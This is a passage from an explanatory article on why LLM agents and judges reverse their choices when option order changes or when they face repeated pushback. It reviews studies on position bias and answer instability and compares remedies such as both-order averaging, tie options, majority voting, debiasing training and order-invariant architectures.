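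The default in this game resembles a record of an earlier choice, because the prompt presents it as the player's own number for the round. If real records work the same way, h can vary within a single model. In the earlier example with a position effect of 1 and a margin of 0.4, lowering h from 1.6 to 0.3 turned an agent that never changed its mind into one that alternated at every step. A small edit to the sentence that reports the last choice might cause such a change.

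The two cases differ in ways that could matter. The models made one choice each, with their reasoning switched off. The pull was also weaker when they could pick only 0, 15 or 30 than when they could pick any of the 31 numbers, so it may be weaker still when a model chooses between two libraries.

### Ten rounds of pushback

Two turns are too few to show whether a model returns to its first choice after changing it. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, follows verdicts over more turns. Nine models released by leading companies in 2025 and 2026 judged texts, deciding, for example, whether a chatbot's reply was safe or whether an AI wrote a passage. The study compares each later verdict with the first, which the researchers obtained at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

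The first tests made changes to the prompt that carry no information. They repeated the prompt, added a random string of characters with an instruction to ignore it, or swapped the order of two opposing arguments about the text. Each model changed between 2% and 9% of its verdicts, averaged over these tests. The table shows the separate results for five of the nine.

| Model | Identical prompt | Random string | Arguments swapped |
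|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 1.1% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.7% | 4.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5 | 4.6% | 6.6% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% |
| Grok-4.1 Reasoning | 11.7% | 11.8% | 5.4% |

For five of the nine models, swapping the arguments changed fewer verdicts than repeating the prompt did, so this test provides little evidence of a separate order effect. This is consistent with the high flip rates on near-identical stories, because that test swapped the order of the options themselves, while this one swapped the order of two arguments about the single text being judged.

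The researchers then challenged the verdicts for ten turns in a row. The mildest script asked whether the judge was sure. Others gave a counterargument, cited an expert, or claimed that three independent reviewers disagreed with the verdict. Averaged over the nine judges, the mildest script changed 10–45% of verdicts, depending on the task. The study's headline range for scripted pushback, 25–71%, matches the task averages for the three-reviewer script when the judge had only two possible verdicts. When another language model wrote a new argument each turn in response to the judge, the range rose to 62–91%.

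These rates are high partly because the researchers chose borderline texts. On an ordinary sample from one of the safety datasets, asking the judge whether it was sure changed 20% of verdicts, compared with 28% on the borderline sample.

A judge's steadiness under harmless changes does little to predict how it reacts to a challenge. Claude 4.6 Opus was the steadiest of the nine judges when nobody disagreed with it, but the fourth easiest to persuade to change its verdict under sustained pressure. When judges changed their verdicts, they moved away from the correct label 56–63% of the time under the scripted challenges and 70% of the time under the adaptive ones.

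With each of the three milder scripts, about 80% of verdicts still matched the first one after two turns, and later turns barely changed that share. Many judges could still have been switching, though. If 20 verdicts out of 100 differ from the first at every turn, they might be the same 20 each time, or some judges might return to their first verdict each turn while an equal number leave theirs. The published rates can't distinguish these cases because they compare each verdict with the first one, not with the one before it.

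Some scripts give a judge more reason than others to return to its first verdict. The counterargument, expert and reviewer scripts always oppose the first verdict, so a judge that has given in faces no further opposition. The "Are you sure?" script challenges the judge's latest verdict, even one it has just adopted. If judges went back and forth in this study, they most likely did so under that script. It also most resembles an agent's ordinary work, since many agents have a step for reviewing their own decisions.

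### "Think again" and the Markov chain

*Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) tested models by asking a multiple-choice question, then sending the same follow-up nine times, either "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong". The main tests used Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-nano, and smaller ones used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025.

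The models mostly did worse when repeatedly asked to reconsider. On a set of maths problems, Gemini's accuracy fell from 40.7% to a low of 30.1% over repeated "Think again" prompts. As a control, the researchers repeated 500 of the problems nine times with no follow-up, and Gemini's accuracy changed by only 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points. The decline therefore came mainly from the requests to reconsider rather than from repeating the question.

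To describe how accuracy changes from turn to turn, they used a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. Here, the two states are a right answer and a wrong one. Let u be the chance that a right answer becomes wrong at the next turn, and v the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. If a is the share of right answers now, the share at the next turn is

a(1 − u) + (1 − a)v

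After many turns, the share of correct answers settles at v/(u + v), where as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. With u = 0.3 and v = 0.2, a model that starts at 60% accuracy drops to 50%, then 45%, then 42.5%, and approaches 40%.

The chain also explains why GPT-4.1-nano, which started at about 10% accuracy on a very hard exam, gained roughly two points as it reconsidered. A model that is mostly guessing and starts below chance will tend to drift up towards it, even if its reasoning hasn't improved.

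He and colleagues estimated u and v from 80% of the questions and used them to predict accuracy on the rest. At the tenth turn under "Think again", the predictions were within 4 percentage points of the actual accuracy. Accuracy also rose and fell between turns, and the researchers suggested that models were switching between right and wrong answers on problems where the models had low confidence.

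A good match on accuracy doesn't confirm that suggestion. Take 100 questions with accuracy already settled at 40%, and use the same u and v. At each turn, 12 right answers become wrong and 12 wrong ones become right. These totals are compatible with very different histories over three answers:

- The same 24 questions change both times. All 24 go from right to wrong to right, or the reverse.
- A different 24 questions change the second time. None goes back.
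- The changes are independent, as the chain assumes. About 6 questions go there and back.

Accuracy is 40% at every turn in all three cases, and the number of changes in each direction is the same. Only the sequence of answers to each question would show which case applies.

Sorting answers into right and wrong can also hide reversals or make other changes look like reversals. The maths problems had five possible answers, so a model that switched from one wrong answer to another and back would appear not to have changed its answer. A model that went from wrong to right to wrong would appear to have returned to its first answer, even if the two wrong answers were different.

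In another experiment, the researchers reworded the question each time they challenged the answer. Averaged over the three challenges, Claude 3.5 Haiku lost 15.7 percentage points on the maths problems, while GPT-4o lost about 3 on a set of general questions. Gemini 1.5 Flash's estimated long-run loss was 4 points with a reworded question and 12 points with a bare challenge. Perhaps restating the problem draws the model's attention back to it, whereas a bare "Think again" mostly suggests that the answer was wrong. If so, an agent that rereads its options may change its choice less often than one that only checks whether it is sure.

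### Back and forth within one line of reasoning

Researchers have observed the pattern A, B, A directly, but inside a model's reasoning before it gives an answer. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let a model reason about a question, then cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn and made the model answer immediately. This showed what the model would have said at every point. The researchers counted a brief flip whenever the answer changed and then changed back within a few sentences.

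The paper reports about three brief flips per piece of reasoning for multiple-choice and numerical questions combined. The number varies a lot by task. The table gives the range across four Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS-20B at two reasoning settings.

| Task | Brief flips per piece of reasoning | Share of cases in which the answer never changed |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.97–2.29 | 50–68% |
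| Numerical problems | 3.40–5.82 | 8–31% |
| Writing a search query | 0.07–0.40 | 54–88% |
| Choosing a tool | 0.01–0.44 | 87–99% |

Tool choice, the task most like an agent's work, had almost no flips, possibly because a single tool clearly suited most requests. The paper doesn't test pairs of interchangeable tools like those in Li, Qiao and Gao, where order had a large effect.

These flips aren't return reversals, because the model doesn't act on the intermediate answers, which it gives only because the researchers interrupt it. Suppose the coding agent writes that library A has better documentation, then that B is faster, then that speed hardly matters for this program. If someone forced an answer after each sentence, the answers might be A, B and A. But the agent hasn't written any code yet, so switching to B and back takes only a little time. Each sentence also brings in a new consideration,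 and the purpose of reasoning is to weigh considerations.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, found a similar pattern in an agent that does act. GPT-OSS-20B moved through a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Its preferred move changed an average of 6.0 times while it reasoned about a single step. The changes became rarer as the reasoning continued and typically stopped about halfway through. The agent then made the one move it preferred at the end.

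Brief flips could still affect actions if a program cut the reasoning short, as some do by limiting how much a model may write before it answers. If the limit fell at different points in the reasoning at steps 4 and 11, the agent might act on A the first time and on B the second, although both lines of reasoning would have ended at A.

Reasoning about one decision thus tends to settle, and there is some evidence that repeated answers do too. *Jagged Judges* cites 2026 work by Kim and colleagues in which a model answered the same question many times. The probabilities of its possible answers shifted over the first several repetitions and then stabilised. But stable probabilities don't guarantee a stable choice. If the model settles on a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B, and draws each answer independently, three answers in a row will still switch and switch back (A, B, A or B, A, B) 24%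 of the time.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies has one agent choose between the same two options three or more times, acting on each choice, with the order of the options changed between choices. Kumaran and colleagues varied whether the model could see its earlier answer, but they collected only two answers and kept the order fixed. *Jagged Judges* and the study by He and colleagues ran for about ten turns, but they challenged the model instead of simply asking it to choose again, and nothing depended on its answers.

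An experiment to fill the gap could give an agent a task that requires a weather forecast at several points, and two tools that can each supply it. At each point, the agent would call one of the tools and receive a real result. The experiment would vary whether the tools stay in the same order or trade places between calls, and whether the agent can see its earlier calls.

Deleting the conversation doesn't always hide the agent's earlier calls. If the agent were choosing between libraries, the code it had already written would still reveal its last choice. Weather tools avoid this problem as long as their results look alike. The researcher should also record which tool the agent called, not just which slot or label it picked, and change the labels in some runs, to distinguish a tendency to repeat the old tool from a tendency to repeat the old label.

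A control would send the first prompt three times in separate conversations to measure how often the choice switches and then switches back through random sampling alone. If an agent with a fixed order and no visible history did this more often than the control, the cause must be the rest of the prompt, which changes as the work goes on.

The next table uses the earlier model to show possible results. It gives the chance of a return within three decisions, again assuming a position effect of 1, a margin of 0.4 and random noise. For the visible history, it uses the rough estimate of h = 2.2 from the experiment on latitudes.

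| | Order fixed | Order alternates |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier choices hidden | 16% | 43% |
| Earlier choices visible | 1% | 4% |

The numbers for a real agent could be different, especially if it is attached to the label, but these help in planning the experiment. About 40 runs in each condition would usually be enough to detect the effect of a changing order if the history is hidden, but it would take roughly 330 if the history is visible, because returns would be rare in both conditions. The tools in each pair would also have to be similarly appealing to the agent, which the researcher could check beforehand with an ordinary swap test. If the agent had a clear favourite, all four percentages would be near zero and the experiment would show very little.

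## Which ways of comparing options prevent return reversals?

Even without that experiment, a developer can make returns less likely by changing how the agent compares its options. The table shows the chance of a return within three decisions under several rules, using the library example, where the model picks A with probability 0.70 when A is listed first and 0.40 when B is listed first. The figures assume that the model can't see its earlier choices and that the list order alternates between decisions unless the table gives another order.

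| Rule | Calls per decision | Return, random draws | Return, temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison | 1 | 33% | 100% |
| One comparison, A always first | 1 | 21% | 0% |
| Both orders, take the higher average probability | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Majority of 11 votes, all in the current list order | 11 | 64% | 100% |
| Majority of 11 votes, each in a random order | 11 | 23% | 25% |
| Switch only if the other library wins in both orders | 1–2 | 5% | 0% |

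### Keeping the order and wording fixed

If the program always lists the libraries in the same order and describes them in the same words, the presentation can't make the agent switch away from A and back. This takes no extra calls, and sorting by name is enough to keep the order the same. Random draws can still cause a return, as the 21% in the table shows.

The first choice also remains biased. At temperature zero, the agent in the example takes whichever library the program lists first and keeps it. Asking again in the same order doesn't correct this. In their study of scoring lists, Xu and colleagues compared the average of ten readings of one fixed list with the average of readings of ten balanced orders. The balanced average correlated significantly better with human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, and never significantly worse. The gain came mainly with strongly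 biased judges.

### Comparing in both orders and averaging

In the earlier choice model, the log-odds of A are m + b when A comes first and m − b when B does, where m is the margin and b the effect of position. Their average is m, so b cancels. Averaging the probabilities instead makes the margin look smaller but never changes which option leads, because A's average probability exceeds one half exactly when m + b is greater than b − m, or when m is positive.

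In the library example, A's average is 0.55, so the agent picks A whichever library is listed first. To prevent return reversals, it has to pick the option with the higher average every time. If it chose at random with a 55% chance of A, it would still make a return reversal within three decisions 25% of the time.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how much using a model's probabilities, rather than only its verdicts, improves accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B compared pairs of answers in both orders and could also call a tie, which earned half a point. Accuracy was 56.7% on the benchmark RewardBench and 57.5% on MT-Bench when the researchers turned each order's probabilities into a verdict and then combined the two verdicts. It rose to 73.1% and 78.1% when they averaged the probabilities before taking a verdict. The two methods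 can differ only on pairs where the verdict changed with the order, so the model's probabilities contained useful information even on those pairs.

Averaging takes two calls and requires access to the probabilities. It also works less well when the model reasons in writing first, because this tends to push the probabilities towards 0 or 1. On RewardBench, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's judgments, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.065 without an explanation and 0.002 with one. If a model's probabilities are near 0 or 1 and it picks A in one order and B in the other, the average is close to one half and a tiny numerical difference could decide the choice.

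With two options, a swap covers every order. With more, developers often use only rotations, such as ABC, BCA and CAB. *Rotation Is Not Enough* (Yuan and Yuan, 2026) shows that rotations miss one kind of order effect. Suppose A benefits from coming before B, B from coming before C, and C from coming before A. Rotation puts each option in every slot once but preserves their circular sequence, so this effect doesn't cancel out. Including the reverse of each order removes it.

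On exam questions with six options, averaging Qwen3.8-27B's answer probabilities over six rotations of the options left 13.5% of the order-related variance. Averaging over another set of six orders left 5.2%. This set included the reverse of each order and placed every pair of options side by side equally often. Two averages of this second kind that started from different orders still gave different answers to 9.7% of questions, compared with 14.2% for rotations.

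Averaging over a few random orders also leaves some order sensitivity when there are many options. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) tested eight remedies on the same small decision model. It measured the gap between the model's average accuracy and the share of questions the model answered correctly in every order tested. The gap was 10.4 points with one call, and 7.0, 5.0 and 3.5 with averaging over two, four and eight random orders.

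Substitutes for the extra calls that use less compute have performed poorly. One method estimates the model's general preference for each slot and removes it from every answer. When Liu and colleagues tested this, the gap widened to 12.5 points, mostly on the three smallest datasets, where the estimates were probably too noisy. Liu and colleagues also suggest that most of the sensitivity varied from question to question, which a single correction for each slot can't remove.

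Another approach is to tell the model to ignore order, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends. When Allouah, Besbes and colleagues tried this with their shopping agents, it didn't help much. The guide also suggests requiring a detailed rationale before the verdict, but Wang and colleagues found that asking for a brief explanation made severe position bias more common. Developers should run a swap test on their own task before relying on either instruction.

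### Allowing ties

Zarei and colleagues found that an "Equal" option usually reduced direct switches between two summaries but often increased total disagreement between the two orders. The effect on an agent depends on what the agent does after a tie.

Suppose an agent keeps its current choice after a tie, and a pair produces a tie in one order and a win for A in the other. The agent may move to A once, but neither order will move it back. Without noise, only pairs whose verdict switches directly from one option to the other when the order changes can cause returns, so for this agent the fall in direct switches matters more than the rise in total disagreement. If the agent instead took the first-listed option after a tie, its choice would change with the order on every pair it called equal in both orders.

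The option to answer "Equal" doesn't help every model. DeepSeek-V3.1 had a higher flip rate with the option when the article came first. How often a judge uses the option can also depend on its reasoning effort. In one run at each level, GPT-OSS-120b answered "Equal" 12.7% of the time at low effort, 5.8% at medium and 2.3% at high.

Zarei and colleagues got better results by combining the option to declare a tie with a separate assessment. The judge first described how well each summary met four criteria, including fluency and factual consistency, without naming a winner. It then used these notes to compare the summaries on each criterion. Total disagreement between the orders fell by 44–65% in all eight combinations of judge and layout, compared with judging by criterion without notes or ties.

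The drawback is that the judges named the same summary in both orders in only 9–29% of comparisons and answered "Equal" both times in 51–67%. Frequent ties are acceptable for an agent deciding whether to abandon a library, because a tie gives it no reason to switch, but they are less useful to an agent that hasn't chosen yet. There were also no human ratings to check whether the summaries the judges called equal were equally good.

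### Taking several votes

Yagubyan used the 50 verdicts on each question to estimate how many votes a judge needs. Across all questions, a single vote matched the majority of all 50 verdicts 86.6% of the time. Three votes raised this to about 90%, and 11 votes to 95%. But on questions where at least 10% of verdicts went against the majority, it took 15 votes to reach 90%, and even 50 were not enough for 95%. These percentages measure agreement with the 50-vote majority, not whether the verdict was correct.

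Yagubyan randomised the order of the answers across votes, and an agent should do the same. If all 11 votes use the current list order, voting removes much of the randomness but leaves the position bias. In the library example, the majority picks A 92% of the time when A comes first and 25% of the time when B comes first. The chance of a return therefore rises from 33% with one vote to 64% with 11.

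Randomising the order fixes that problem, but majority voting is still unreliable for a pair this close. Each vote then has a 55% chance of going to A, so a majority of 11 votes picks A only 63% of the time. Reaching 95% would take about 270 votes. Averaging the probabilities from just two calls gives a steadier answer.

### Switching only if the challenger wins in both orders

An agent can also require more evidence before leaving its current choice. Suppose it uses A. It compares A and B in fresh conversations, once in each order, and switches only if B wins both times. If A wins the first comparison, it can skip the second.

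Without noise, this rule makes a return impossible. For B to win in both orders, m + b and m − b must both be negative, so m must be below −|b|. The agent goes back only if A wins in both orders, which requires m to be above |b|. No margin can satisfy both conditions, so the agent switches at most once. This holds even if the position effect isn't additive, as long as the verdict for each order stays the same, because A and B can't both win in both orders.

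The fresh conversations matter because they hide the current choice from the model. If the model could see it, the two thresholds would become −(|b| + h) and |b| + h, where h is the pull of that choice. The proof would then fail if h were negative and |h| > |b|, as might happen with a model that tends to repeat an old label after the options have swapped places.

The drawback is that the agent keeps its current option whenever the margin is smaller than the position effect, even if that option is slightly worse. If the agent in the example starts with B, it never switches to A, although its margin favours A by 0.22.

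*When the Judge Acts* (2026) offers some evidence that ignoring choices that change with the order of the options can do little harm. A Qwen model was asked to choose the best image for each of 300 prompts, and it picked the same image in every tested order for 46% of them. On those prompts, its choices beat random selection by 0.123 on the study's scale, compared with 0.047 over all prompts. If every prompt counts equally in these figures, its choices on the other 54% were no better than random, so ignoring them would lose nothing.

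The result from Wang and colleagues is less favourable to requiring a win in both orders, because Llama's probabilities were informative even on pairs where its verdicts differed between orders. An agent could use both methods. It could average the probabilities for its first choice, when it has nothing to lose by switching, and require a win in both orders for later choices.

Drawing verdicts at random weakens the guarantee. In the example, an agent using A switches with probability 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18 at each decision, and an agent using B with probability 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.28. The chance of a return is 5% within three decisions but 62% within ten. In a long task, the agent should therefore take the more probable verdict in each order instead of drawing one.

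*Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses a related rule to improve training data. A model revises an answer and then judges the old and new versions. If it prefers the new one, it keeps that version and revises again, for up to ten rounds. Otherwise it stops. In up to 72.5% of comparisons, GPT-4 preferred the results to those of revision without a judge.

When the researchers repeated the judgments with the two versions in random order, the judge agreed with its original decision 100% of the time for the first revision and about 80% by the fourth. For the final choice between the last accepted version and the rejected one, agreement was close to 50%. The decision to stop was therefore nearly random, which is expected when the versions are almost equally good.

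Refine-n-Judge avoids returns even with a judge this unreliable, because it never compares a replaced version again. A coding agent could likewise refuse to reconsider any library it dropped. But it could not then return to library A after the maintainers fixed a security hole, whereas the both-orders rule allows a return when new information changes the margin.

### Making the judge itself insensitive to order

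Developers can also train the judge, if they have the access to do so. *J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adapts a common training method that samples several verdicts on one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a judge is always right when the better answer comes first and always wrong when it comes second. Within each order, all its verdicts score the same, so the usual method has nothing to reinforce. J4R also compares each verdict's score with the average over both orders, which is one half here, so training reinforces the correct verdicts and discourages the wrong ones. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge outperformed GPT-4o by 6.7% on tests of reasoning.

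*J1* (2025) gives the judge an extra reward only when it is right in both orders. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) randomises the order during training and reports stable scores when the answers are swapped. In the same tests, changing the order moved the score of another judge, RRM-7B, by 46.2 points on one benchmark.

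Training of this kind doesn't guarantee the same verdict in both orders. J4R and J1 also require pairs with a known better answer, so they don't directly teach a judge what to do with two equally good libraries. Shuffling the options did little in the test by Liu and colleagues, where four passes through the training data, with a new order each time, reduced the gap from 10.4 to 9.5 points.

Changing the architecture can remove the effect of order completely. Liu and colleagues got their best results from tree attention, a version of the approach in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*. It hides the options' order and stops them from attending to each other, but lets each one attend to the question. The gap fell to zero. Average accuracy stayed at 67.9% when they trained the model with tree attention, and fell by 1.1 points when they applied it to a model that was already trained. Tree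 attention needs only one call, though each training step took about 20% longer.

How the model separates the options affects its accuracy. When Liu and colleagues processed each option separately from the question as well as from the other options, order still had no effect, but accuracy fell to 60.5%. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) proves order invariance for a similar design that adapts existing language models, and reports equal or better performance with no increase in running time. *LightDecision-1* (2026) processes the options separately and then lets them exchange information without position labels, so the model can compare them directly while their probabilities stay the same in any order.

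All these designs require access to the model's internals, so a developer who uses a commercial model over the internet can't add them. An agent built on such a model could still pass the comparison to a small decision model that uses one of these designs. The order of the two libraries would then not affect the choice, but a change in how the agent described them still could.
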